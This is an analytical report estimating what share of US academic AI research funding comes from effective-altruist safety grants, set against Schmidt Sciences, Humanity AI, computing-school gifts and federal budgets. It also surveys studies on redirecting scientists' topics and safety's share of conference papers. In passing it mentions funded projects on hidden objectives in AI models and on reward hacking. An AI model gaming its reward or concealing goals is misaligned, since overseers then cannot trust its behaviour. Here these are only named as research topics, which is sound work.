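Anthropic is the hardest donor to classify, because Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among its early investors. But investors don't normally choose a company's research grants, and Anthropic has many other shareholders. Counting its grants as effective-altruist money would also mix a philanthropic movement's funding with the AI industry's, though critics of all catastrophic-risk research could reasonably count them that way.

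Company funding for AI safety may be becoming harder to value. In September 2026, Mercor, which supplies AI companies with human experts, announced a $5 million safety fund open to universities in the United States and Britain. The awards can cover researchers' hours, fees for using AI models, and the time of experts from Mercor's platform. If a professor takes half of an award in expert time, the university may report only the other half as research spending.

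## Other foundations' AI grants to universities

Foundations and large donors outside effective altruism gave universities roughly $66 million for AI in 2025, more than three times the estimated $20 million in effective-altruist safety grants. But nearly half of the $66 million paid scientists in other fields to use AI, and much of the rest was gifts to computing schools, which also teach. If we count only grants to people who study AI itself, the two groups of funders gave similar amounts.

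### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supplied most of the countable money. Its largest AI programme at universities is the AI in Science fellowship, which supports about 160 postdoctoral researchers and 20 faculty members a year at nine universities, according to Schmidt Sciences. The fellowship started as a $148 million initiative. Its term at the University of Chicago is five years from January 2023, according to the university's *New Schmidt Futures Fellowship at UChicago to Foster Next Generation of AI-Driven Scientists*.

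If the other eight universities have the same term, the programme is worth $29.6 million a year, about 50% more than the estimate for all effective-altruist safety grants to universities. The programme's total comes to about $164,000 a year per fellow, which is plausible for a salary plus training. However, most of the fellows aren't AI researchers. Oxford's fellows come from across its mathematical, physical and life sciences departments and apply AI to subjects such as cosmology (University of Oxford, 2025). Few of the programme's fellows would otherwise have been studying algorithmic bias or AI safety.

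AI2050, a fellowship for research that helps society benefit from AI, is closer to the work that critics have in mind. The Schmidts committed $125 million to it over five years, according to Schmidt Sciences (2024), which would be $25 million a year. The awards announced so far are smaller:

| AI2050 fellows | Maximum total | Years | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (26 fellows) | $12.5 million | 2 | $6.3 million |
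| 2024 (25 fellows) | $12 million | 2 | $6.0 million |
| 2025 (28 fellows) | $18 million | 3 | $6.0 million |
| 2026 (28 fellows) | $16 million | 3 | $5.3 million |

The total rose by half between 2024 and 2025, but the yearly amount didn't change because the awards became a year longer. AI2050 funded two groups of fellows at once and provided about $12 million in 2025, half of what the headline commitment implies. Extra money that some fellows receive for computing and collaborations may explain part of the difference.

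The AI2050 fellows work on very different things. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) describes three projects at Carnegie Mellon: AI agents that help with scientific discovery, methods to steer robots away from unsafe behaviour, and ways for AI agents to verify each other's commitments. At MIT, one new fellow studies how to train AI models effectively, and another studies how to turn patterns that AI finds into testable theories (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*).

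Some AI2050 awards resemble Coefficient Giving's grants. Jacob Steinhardt, whose Berkeley lab Open Philanthropy has also funded, and Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety were both 2023 fellows. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes a project at the research nonprofit FAR.AI to find and remove hidden objectives in AI models. Because a few fellows work at nonprofits, universities receive slightly less than $12 million a year.

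Schmidt Sciences also awarded $11 million in December 2025 to 23 teams that use AI in the humanities. One team, at Harvard, received $600,000 for tools to compare historical documents in several languages, according to The Harvard Gazette. The foundation announced another $10 million for AI and the humanities in October 2026. These awards came too late to count towards 2025, but they would add several million dollars a year from 2026.

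### Gifts to computing schools

The largest single gifts come from wealthy individuals who want to found a school or college. Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave MIT $350 million in 2018 for a college of computing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $40 million for a computing school at the University of Washington, and Nvidia executive Dwight Diercks gave $34 million to the Milwaukee School of Engineering.

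Comparing Schwarzman's whole $350 million gift with the estimated $20 million a year in effective-altruist safety grants to universities is misleading. A university invests an endowment and usually spends only 4–5% of it each year, so that the fund can last indefinitely. At 4.5%, the gift would pay out about $15.8 million a year, less than the safety grants. The college can expect that income every year, though, whereas most safety grants end after two to five years.

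If all three gifts were endowments, they would pay out about $19.1 million a year. The true figure could be lower, because money spent on a building produces no payout, or higher, because investments have grown since 2018. Computing schools also pay for teaching and non-AI research. If 35% of the payout went to AI, the same share as at the National Science Foundation's computing directorate, the gifts would provide about $6.7 million a year for AI.

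### Money for present social harms

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, has by far the largest budget devoted to AI's effects on society. It plans to spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation. That is $100 million a year, five times the estimate for effective-altruist safety grants to universities, but little of it seems likely to reach university AI labs.

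The coalition made its first joint grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million. None of the named recipients is a university. They include the Distributed AI Research Institute, the nonprofit that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the accountability of AI companies.

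Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers a further $10 million for projects led by workers, students, artists and other communities, but excludes "research-only" projects. A computer scientist could help a union audit workplace software, for example, but couldn't get a grant just to study bias in language models.

The joint grants and the open call make up less than 4% of the $500 million. The ten foundations will presumably give most of the rest through their separate grant programmes, which may well include universities. If universities received 10% of the total, they would get $10 million a year. But the 10% is a guess, and the foundations might have spent some of the $500 million on similar work anyway.

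By 2017, a joint initiative on AI ethics and governance at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had raised $26 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its donors included the Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. In 2016, the effective-altruist funder Open Philanthropy had made its first grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the best-known AI safety centre, for just over a fifth of that amount.

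### Which purpose received the most?

The table below shows the yearly value in 2025 of the grants and gifts whose size is known. It leaves out Humanity AI, which was only starting to make grants.

| Source | Total | How it is spread | Yearly amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Science fellowships | $148 million | 5 years | $29.6 million | Applying AI to science |
| Three gifts to computing schools | $424 million | 4.5% payout (assumed) | $19.1 million | Building AI, and computing in general |
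| AI2050 fellows from 2023 and 2024 | $24.5 million | 2 years | $12.3 million | Mixed |
| Schmidt Sciences' safety programme | $10 million | 2 years (assumed) | $5.0 million | Severe risks |
| Total | | | $66.0 million | |

Donors outside effective altruism gave the most to building AI or applying it to science, about $49 million a year even without counting AI2050. They gave $5 million, plus some part of AI2050, to work on severe risks.

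The ranking is less certain once effective-altruist grants are included. Severe risks would then have received about $25 million, or $46 million if effective-altruist grants were at the top of their range, $41 million. In the latter case, adding a quarter of AI2050's money would bring severe risks level with building and applying AI. The result is even closer without the computing schools, at $30 million for science and $25 million for severe risks, and both figures are too rough to tell which was larger.

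Work on AI's present social harms probably received the least money, but this is the least reliable part of the ranking. Social harms work would overtake building and applying AI in the next few years only if universities received about half of Humanity AI's money, and its first grants suggest they will receive less.

The $66 million figure is probably too low, because it covers only a few large gifts and omits the Simons, Sloan and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Simons supports mathematics and basic science, and its *At the Simons Science Summit, Leaders Explore How AI Is Transforming Scientific Discovery* (2026) shows its interest in AI as a research tool. Its grants, and probably Sloan's, would mostly add to the money for science. Schmidt Sciences may also give more than the table shows. It says its *2025 Impact Report* does not cover everything it supports, and Kindora, a directory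 of funders, puts the annual giving of one of the Schmidts' funds at $228.7 million across all fields.

McGovern is harder to classify. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it as a donor to the industry-led AI Safety Fund, along with the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which also belongs to Humanity AI. Some foundations therefore fund work on both present harms and severe risks, so we can't assign all of a foundation's money to one purpose based on its reputation.

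### Does Schmidt's safety programme count as effective-altruist?

Schmidt Sciences' safety programme could reasonably be counted with either effective-altruist AI safety grants or other funding for academic AI research. In February 2025 the foundation announced $10 million for 27 projects to test and evaluate large language models, an average of about $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety provided computing and OpenAI provided access to its models, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).

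The foundation has since chosen another 21 projects, on risks from models that use more computing time to reason before they answer. It hasn't published a total for these, but the University of Washington received $300,000, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), and Ohio State University received $92,364. If the other awards fall between these amounts, the 21 awards total about $2 million to $6 million.

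Schmidt Sciences had three larger calls for proposals that closed between May and August 2026, covering trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of interacting AI agents. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $20 million to AI safety in 2026. But the foundation had announced no winners from the three calls by 1 November, and the programme's leader left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. If the foundation awards the money, most of it will probably reach labs in 2027 or later.

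There are good reasons to count these grants with the effective-altruist ones. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists predicting misalignment in advanced AI systems as its first research aim, and its projects include preventing reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The programme's five advisers include Ajeya Cotra, listed as a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy; JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; and Percy Liang, whose Stanford research Open Philanthropy has funded.

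Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving have also funded some of the same academics, including Daniel Kang at Illinois and Huan Sun at Ohio State. Faculty at Ohio State have won at least $592,364 from Schmidt Sciences for safety research, in addition to their grants from Coefficient Giving.

Judged by where its money and staff come from, Schmidt Sciences is not an effective-altruist funder. Its advisers don't supply its money, which comes from the Schmidts' Google fortune. According to Manifund, most of the foundation's AI work aims to make AI more useful or speed up its progress, which many people worried about catastrophe would hesitate to fund. Its safety projects also include ordinary work on privacy and software reliability. One of its first grantees was Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

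The choice affects some comparisons much more than others. Each cell below lists the amount for effective-altruist grants first, then the amount for other donors.

| What the comparison includes, per year | Schmidt's safety grants counted as other money | Schmidt's safety grants counted as effective-altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $20 million and $66 million | $25 million and $61 million |
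| Without gifts to computing schools | $20 million and $47 million | $25 million and $42 million |
| Also without AI in Science | $20 million and $17 million | $25 million and $12 million |

In the broadest comparison, other donors gave far more than effective-altruist donors, whichever side the safety programme is counted on. In the narrowest, which covers only grants for research on AI and its effects, moving the programme's $5 million to the effective-altruist side turns a rough tie into a two-to-one lead for that side. The figures omit grants from Simons, Sloan and others, and including a few large ones could reverse that lead.

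Critics who object to all catastrophic-risk research would count Schmidt's money with the safety grants anyway. The programme could either support or weaken Gebru's narrower charge. Effective altruists may have persuaded a much broader science funder to adopt their priorities, partly through its advisers. Or safety research may appeal to donors with no stake in the movement, in which case some of the academics would probably have found money for it without effective-altruist grants.

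## The shares worked out

In 2025, effective-altruist safety grants to universities were about 0.5% of what US universities spend on computing research, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 1%. They were about 1.5% of the part that goes to AI, and about 18% of the part that nonprofits pay for. All three percentages use the same estimate of $20 million a year in grants, so people who quote very different percentages may still agree on the size of the grants.

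The calculation is a single division:

*share = university amount ÷ research funding*

For all computing research, the share is $20 million ÷ $3,955.5 million = 0.51%. The table shows the same calculation for the low, middle and high estimates of the university amount. The spending figures are for fiscal 2024 and come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), except for the AI portion, which is an estimate. The last two rows are federal budgets for the same year.

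| Compared with | Size | $9 million | $20 million | $41 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All university computing research | $3,955.5 million | 0.23% | 0.51% | 1.0% |
| The AI part of it (35%, assumed) | About $1,370 million | 0.66% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Computing, electrical engineering and mathematics | $9,535.7 million | 0.09% | 0.21% | 0.43% |
| Federally funded computing research | $2,597.4 million | 0.35% | 0.77% | 1.6% |
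| Business-funded computing research | $188.4 million | 4.8% | 11% | 22% |
| Nonprofit-funded computing research | $109.6 million | 8.2% | 18% | 37% |
| AI budget of NSF's computing directorate | $342.2 million | 2.6% | 5.8% | 12% |
| Federal AI budget, core and crosscut | $3,911.3 million | 0.23% | 0.51% | 1.0% |

### What the percentages measure

The AI row is the most relevant to the claim that these donors skewed academic AI research as a whole. Its middle estimate of 1.5% rises to 2% if AI receives only a quarter of computing money and falls to 1% if AI receives half. Combining the most extreme assumptions gives a range of 0.5% to 4%. At 1.5%, a department that spends $20 million a year on AI would get $300,000 of it from safety grants, enough for nearly three doctoral students at the earlier example's $110,000 a year each. Few departments are close to this average, since a handful of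 labs receive much of the money.

The federal and business rows each compare the size of two separate funders. Safety grants equal 11% of the company funding counted in the business row, but they are not part of that funding. The business row leaves out most donated computing and many gifts, so a fuller count of company support would lower the percentage.

The nonprofit percentage is high partly because foundations pay for so little computing research. Nonprofits fund 5.7% of university research across all fields but only 2.8% in computing. They spend more on political science ($119.0 million) than on computing, although universities' total spending on political science is less than a sixth as large. A grantmaker can therefore become a major foundation funder of computer science with a sum that would be a tiny fraction of the $2.5 billion nonprofits spend on health sciences research.

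The comparison with the National Science Foundation (NSF) is useful because many AI professors apply to its computing directorate for money. But a budget pays for new awards as well as instalments on old ones, so whole awards match it better than annualised amounts do. With the earlier rough figure of $30 million for Coefficient Giving's technical awards to universities in 2025, the ratio is 9% instead of 6%.

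The last row gives the same percentages as the first only by coincidence, since much of the federal AI budget never reaches a university.

### Where the two sides don't match

The nonprofit row already includes some safety grants, so dividing by it partly compares the grants with themselves. If $10 million of the $109.6 million was safety money, other nonprofits paid for $99.6 million. Adding the $20 million in safety grants for 2025 gives a total of $119.6 million, of which safety grants are 17%. The correction is small for the middle estimate but grows with the size of the grants.

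A bigger problem is that universities report gifts for research under "all other sources", and several safety awards are gifts. Adding that row to the nonprofit row raises the total to $217.4 million and lowers the middle estimate from 18% to 9%. This probably overcorrects, because "all other sources" also includes money from foreign governments and other universities.

Some safety grants may be missing from the computing rows because Berkeley seems to report most of its computer scientists under engineering. Berkeley's three main current grants, for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Jacob Steinhardt's lab and the InterACT Lab, come to about $3.6 million a year, nearly a fifth of the middle estimate. Nonprofit funding for computing, electrical engineering and mathematics combined was $264.6 million, and $20 million is 7.6% of that. This wider group includes plenty of work on circuits and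 pure mathematics, so 7.6% is better as a lower figure than as a replacement for 18%.

The denominators cover only US research, but some of the grants went abroad. The low estimate already excludes the Oxford governance centre. Removing the centre's funding, which the high estimate doubled, lowers that estimate from $41 million to about $36 million, or 0.9% of US computing research. Some of the money from the 2025 technical call may also have gone abroad.

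The years also differ, because fiscal 2024 ended in June 2024 for most universities, before most of the grants in the 2025 estimate. Averaging the earlier ranges for 2023 and 2024 gives $5.5 million to $19 million in grants over roughly the same twelve months as fiscal 2024. That is 0.14% to 0.48% of all computing research and 5% to 17% of the nonprofit row. Alternatively, if computing research grew by another 9.4% in fiscal 2025, it reached about $4.3 billion, and $20 million was 0.46% of it.

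Spending may also lag behind the annualised awards. Half of the $20 million comes from the 2025 technical call. If universities spent none of that money in its first year, the total would fall to $10 million and its share of computing research to 0.25%. The delayed spending would then appear in 2026 and 2027.

Overhead works in the other direction. Correcting for the lower rate on safety grants raises the middle estimate to about 0.6% of the total.

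Errors in the survey itself are minor by comparison. Of 925 institutions, 881 responded, and NCSES (2025) estimated only 0.4% of total research spending. NCSES thinks the most likely source of error is universities whose records don't fit the survey's categories, which is the problem at Berkeley.

### How much would have to change?

Safety grants would need to reach $198 million a year to make up 5% of university computing research funding. That is almost ten times the middle estimate of $20 million, nearly five times the high one, and more than half of everything Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Cuts to other funding could not plausibly raise the share to 5%. For $20 million to be 5%, university computing research funding would have to shrink by 90%. Subtracting the estimated $150 million in NSF computing awards that universities lost in 2026 only raises the share from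 0.51% to 0.53%.

The grants come much closer to 5% when compared with funding for AI research alone. Reaching 5% would take about $69 million a year if AI receives 35% of computing money, or $49 million if it receives a quarter. The high estimate of $41 million is not far below the second figure. It is fairly safe to say that the grants were under 5% of academic AI research funding in 2025, but that could change quickly.

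How quickly the shares change depends on where the 2026 money goes. If, hypothetically, universities received a tenth of $1 billion, that $100 million would equal 2.5% of all spending on computing research in fiscal 2024, 7.3% of the AI part and 91% of the nonprofit row. If other nonprofits kept paying for $99.6 million, safety grants would make up half of the new nonprofit total.

These figures also count the whole $100 million in one year. Spread over two years, it would be $50 million a year, or 1.3% of computing research and 46% of the 2024 nonprofit row, before adding older grants. If Coefficient Giving then committed the same amount in 2027, the two sets of grants would overlap and universities would have the full $100 million a year. When giving is steady, yearly spending eventually equals yearly awards, however long the grants last.

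If safety grants total $1 billion a year, universities would need to receive about 20% of the money every year for the grants to reach 5% of computing research funding. That is possible, but the largest awards announced in 2026 went to independent organisations, and even 10% may be too high an estimate of the universities' share.

### Published comparisons

Several authors have compared safety funding with public or corporate money. None of the comparisons below is between safety grants to universities and funding for university AI research, and these mismatches can change the answer by a factor of 20 or more.

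*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post updated in January 2025, has the most useful figures. A table in its comments puts AI safety funding for 2024 at $111.2 million, and the post gives NSF's annual budget for computer science research as about $1 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 11%, about 22 times the share calculated here for 2025.

Both numbers are wrong for this comparison. The $111.2 million covers all recipients, most of them presumably outside universities, and about a fifth of it came from NSF, OpenAI and an industry-led fund. The $1 billion leaves out every other funder, including the Defense Department, which alone pays for more than $1 billion of university computing research. Both numbers also include the same $10 million of NSF money. Dividing the university amount for 2024, $2 million to $13 million, by all funding for university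 computing research gives 0.05% to 0.33%.

The numerator is also uncertain. A reader's earlier table on the same page came to $189 million for the same year, including $30 million each for the Future of Life Institute and AI companies. The later table lists only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which now reports $168 million for a broader set of work.

According to the overview, the federal figures may also include some effective-altruist money, because Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million AI safety programme that NSF announced for 2023 and 2024. The survey form for fiscal 2024, in a copy posted by Oklahoma State University, asks universities to report the original source of funds when possible, but a university that receives one cheque from NSF may well report all of it as federal. That would put about $2.5 million a year of effective-altruist money in the federal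 row, which is too little to affect the federal percentage but is about an eighth of the middle estimate. The other $15 million was public money for research on much the same topics, so a count of effective-altruist grants leaves out some academic safety funding.

Other authors compare public research with corporate research and leave out safety grants. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. The $1.5 billion looks more like a total federal AI budget, which would include money for government laboratories and companies, because federal funding for university computing research on all topics, including defence, came to only $2.6 billion in 2024. If the $1.5 billion did all go to academic research,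 the $3 million to $6 million in safety grants to universities in 2021 would equal 0.2% to 0.4% of it.

Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) states that 11 major US safety organisations will spend $133 million in 2025, less than the leading AI companies spend in a day. For this to be true, the companies would need to spend more than $48 billion a year between them, which is plausible if the total includes data centres. Both figures are for spending, but neither measures funding for academic research, since the first covers independent safety organisations and the second covers companies. Mistaking the $133 million for grants to universities would imply that safety funders gave more for computing research than all nonprofits combined.

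Some of the largest ratios compare a yearly amount with a stock of wealth. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) contrasts Open Philanthropy's $46 million in 2023 with 1% of the assets held by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds, which is about $330 billion, or some 7,000 times as much, though it describes the two as "not comparable". If investors treated the $330 billion like a university endowment and spent 4.5% a year, that would be about $15 billion, a little over 300 times Open Philanthropy's amount. Neither ratio involves academic research funding, because the paper proposes that investors reward responsible AI companies.

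Pledges cause a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes known funding for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, as small relative to AI investment. It cites $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Yet its list of resilience funding includes a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, equal to 74% of that investment. The pledge also covers other causes, and the report gives no period for it. Spread over ten years, it would be $2.5 billion a year, or 7% of the 2024 investment, including the money for other causes. The same list includes British government grants for safeguarding societal systems, worth up to £4 million in total, which are much closer in scale to what a university group receives.

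Comparisons between causes are no better suited to the question. Coefficient Giving compared safety with climate philanthropy to argue that safety needs more donors. Most of the $450–750 million this comparison implies for safety doesn't go to universities. If all of it did, it would equal 11–19% of spending on computing research at US universities.

The share can also be estimated by counting people instead of dollars. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post, puts the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. It also cites a review of the previous year's safety research that included about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. That is about 0.1% of the academic number. The post includes a guess that only a third of effective-altruist safety work took place at universities, which would reduce the share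 to about 0.04%. These counts are worldwide, and a list of published authors misses many students, so they can't confirm the American funding shares. They do suggest that the movement's presence in academic AI was very small before the large grants of 2021 and 2022.

The post was meant to show that ordinary academic work contributes at least as much to safety as the movement does, to within a factor of about ten. It estimates what fraction of AI research concerns the safety of current systems, how much of that would carry over to far more advanced ones, and how much research on making AI more capable overlaps with both. It then discounts academic work by 80% because that work isn't aimed directly at the problem. Commenters thought the discount should be larger, and one guessed that effective-altruist researchers did about 70% of the work by value. The disagreement affects what counts as safety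 research, but not the funding shares in the table, which depend on who paid.

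## Whether sums this size can shift AI research in general

Grants worth about 1.5% of US academic AI spending probably can't redirect the whole field by paying established researchers to change topics, because getting them to switch is expensive. Safety's share of papers at leading AI conferences has still grown from under 1% to between 6% and 8% in six or seven years. But most of those papers have no visible link to a safety funder, and the share rose fastest just after capable language models became widely available, so the grants probably explain only a small part of the growth.

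### How a grant changes what people study

Much of the direct effect comes through students. A professor who wins a safety grant can hire a doctoral student to work on the subject, and the student's papers and first job will often be in the same area. At $110,000 a year per student, as in the earlier example, the estimated $20 million a year in safety grants would support about 180 students. Computing time has a similar effect, since a lab with a new cluster tends to pick projects that need one.

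A call for proposals can also influence researchers who win nothing, because they adjust their plans to suit the funder and some keep the new idea after a rejection. Large grants also signal which topics will have jobs and money in a few years. A student may choose interpretability because two professors elsewhere have just received grants for it, even though the funder never pays that student.

These effects will be larger if researchers can't redirect much of their other money. In the imaginary department described earlier, they could choose the topic for only 15% of AI spending. If that were true nationally, researchers could redirect about $205 million of the estimated $1.37 billion, and the $20 million in safety grants would equal nearly 10% of that amount. If they could choose the topic for 30% of spending, the grants would equal about 5%. Both percentages are somewhat too high, because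 they compare all the safety money, including instalments on old grants, with only the uncommitted part of other funding.

Unrestricted money can matter a lot to a researcher who wants to change fields. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* describes how such money, from his endowed chair, helped the physicist Mark Raizen leave a field in which he had funding and a reputation. But researchers may use unrestricted money to pursue interests the funder doesn't share. If a safety grant leaves a professor free to study anything, the funder has little influence over the research beyond choosing the professor.

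### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best-known estimate of this cost comes from the economist Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), which used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH lets scientists propose their own topics but also sets money aside for topics it has chosen. Myers measured how closely each call for applications on a chosen topic resembled a scientist's earlier publications. He then estimated how the decision to apply depended on that similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of competitors.

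Similarity to their earlier work affected whether scientists applied for a grant far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity affected the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. NIH had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work, according to the working-paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

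One standard deviation is a small change of direction. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The plausible next projects within one standard deviation of the average include other virology projects, such as a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine for a monkey virus and a method of tracking genetic changes in viruses.

NIH's targeted awards were about 65% larger than those a scientist could expect for continuing their existing research, not four times as large, according to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019). The two figures are compatible if most applicants already worked close to the topic and so had to change topic by much less than one standard deviation.

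The fourfold figure could be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which suggests that scientists found these topics less attractive than most. If NIH also offered more money for the least attractive topics, scientists would seem less responsive to money than they are.

### The estimate applied to safety grants

At $1 million a year per scientist, $20 million would move 20 scientists by one standard deviation. That is about 7% of the 267 computer science professors the Abdallas looked up at four leading universities, and roughly one in every 4,000 to 5,000 academic computer scientists working on AI worldwide.

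The dollar figure may be less relevant to AI than the fourfold increase. The two match only for a scientist who would otherwise receive about $333,000 a year. If the alternative is a grant that pays for one doctoral student, quadrupling it costs an extra $330,000 a year, so the same money moves three times as many people. Students who haven't yet chosen a topic cost even less to move, because they have no established research programme to give up. The table shows the results for the low, middle and high estimates of the university amount in 2025.

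| Who changes direction | Yearly cost per person | $9 million | $20 million | $41 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, at Myers's dollar figure | $1,000,000 | 9 | 20 | 41 |
| Professor, at four times a $110,000 grant | $330,000 extra | 27 | 61 | 124 |
| New doctoral student | $110,000 | 82 | 182 | 373 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that every dollar pays someone to change direction, but a large part of the money goes to people who already worked on safety, such as the researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. If the grants in the 2022 deep-learning round lasted two years, recipients got an average of about $301,000 a year. By Myers's estimate, that is too little to make most professors change direction very much, so the round probably attracted people whose work was already close to the topic.

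Switching research topics is probably easier in AI than in biomedicine. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical lab equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning group can usually study a new question with the same processors and much of the same code. AI papers also take months instead of years, so an unsuccessful project wastes less time. Researchers who already study adversarial attacks on image classifiers can start attacking language models without retraining.

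AI researchers could also be harder to redirect because many can turn to company gifts, consulting or a job in industry if they dislike a funder's topics. Myers's data come from 2002 to 2009, so $1 million then would be considerably more in today's money. On the other hand, recent cuts to the National Science Foundation have left professors with fewer alternatives, and a safety grant may now buy a larger change than in 2022. Even if the cost in AI were a tenth of Myers's dollar figure, $20 million would shift only 200 researchers to modestly different topics.

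### Do researchers stay with the new topic?

Sponsors in other sciences have had mixed success with targeted grants. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) compares the text of 21 grant calls that a Swedish foundation issued between 2011 and 2018 with the later publications of winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied. Applicants' research moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants' did, but winners' research moved no more than that of rejected applicants.

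This could mean that the calls influenced everyone who applied, because writing a proposal gave them new ideas and collaborators. If so, Open Philanthropy's $40 million call in 2025 may have changed the work of many researchers it never paid. It could also mean that people applied because they were already moving towards the topic, in which case the money changed little. Mancuso and Broström say in the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), that they haven't definitively separated the two explanations.

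*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in the US. Funded scientists moved closer to the topic of their grant than matched scientists did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Swedish result, since the matched scientists may not have applied for the same grants. But it suggests that a funder's efforts to recruit outsiders make a difference, and AI safety funders have tried to recruit them through courses, fellowships and start-up money for new labs.

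The changes often don't last. Mancuso and Broström report that, in Myers's data, the winners' publications drifted away from the target topic again a few years after the award. A study of Swiss and Norwegian grants also found no long-term shift, according to *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched* in Science|Business. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) supports the view that funders get more from researchers who already work in an area than from newcomers. If AI is similar, a safety funder would have to keep paying professors for them to stay on the topic. Funding students might have a more lasting effect, because they can go on to make a career of their thesis subject.

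#### When the signal matters more than the grant

Researchers also respond to funders who haven't given them anything. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studied US economists after reports in early 2025 that federal agencies were screening grants for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". It compared universities where federal money made up an above-median share of research spending with those where it made up less.

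At the more dependent universities, the probability that a paper used a flagged word in the context of gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points relative to the others. The fall was about the same when Rohner and colleagues excluded papers that acknowledged federal money. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned these subjects, so economists seem to have changed their topics as well as their vocabulary. When Rohner and colleagues classified each author by their own university instead of their team's, the effect was only 1.2 percentage points and not statistically significant.

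*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports a related pattern among US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. They had more trouble getting funding as relations with China worsened, and were more likely to change topics. Those who changed topics did slightly better in total funding than those who didn't.

These studies support the critics' view that researchers anticipate what funders want. But they concern the federal government, which pays for about two-thirds of university computing research and can cancel grants across a whole university. An effective-altruist funder can make a topic look promising but can't put a department's other work at risk. Companies also send competing signals, and they offer AI graduates far more jobs.

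### Safety's share of AI papers

If safety grants had redirected AI research in general, safety should make up a noticeably larger share of AI papers. Estimates of that share vary widely because researchers disagree about what counts as safety research.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO uses a machine-learning model to apply a very broad definition, covering safety, security and related concerns, to English-language articles worldwide. The yearly number rose by 312% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the whole field was growing too.

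In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They counted a paper as safety research only if it focused on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They found 34 such papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

Two other counts cover similar conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a forum post with data up to 2026, classifies 55,794 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which risks from information are the largest category.

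| Count | What it treats as safety | Papers covered | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Safety, security and related concerns | AI articles worldwide | About 2% (2018–2023) |
| *Brainrot* | Broad, including information risks | Leading AI conferences | 9% (2022), 12% (2025) |
| Silva and Oduro | Alignment, interpretability and security of highly capable systems | Ten AI conferences | 0.5% (2020), 6.4% (2025) |
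| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier AI safety and misalignment | Three machine-learning conferences | 0.3% (2019), 8.3% (2026) |

ETO uses one of the broadest definitions of safety research but finds the smallest recent share, probably because its total includes the many AI papers that never appear at a leading conference, such as applications in medicine and engineering. Safety has become a visible minority subject at the conferences AI professors care about most, but it remains marginal in AI research as a whole.

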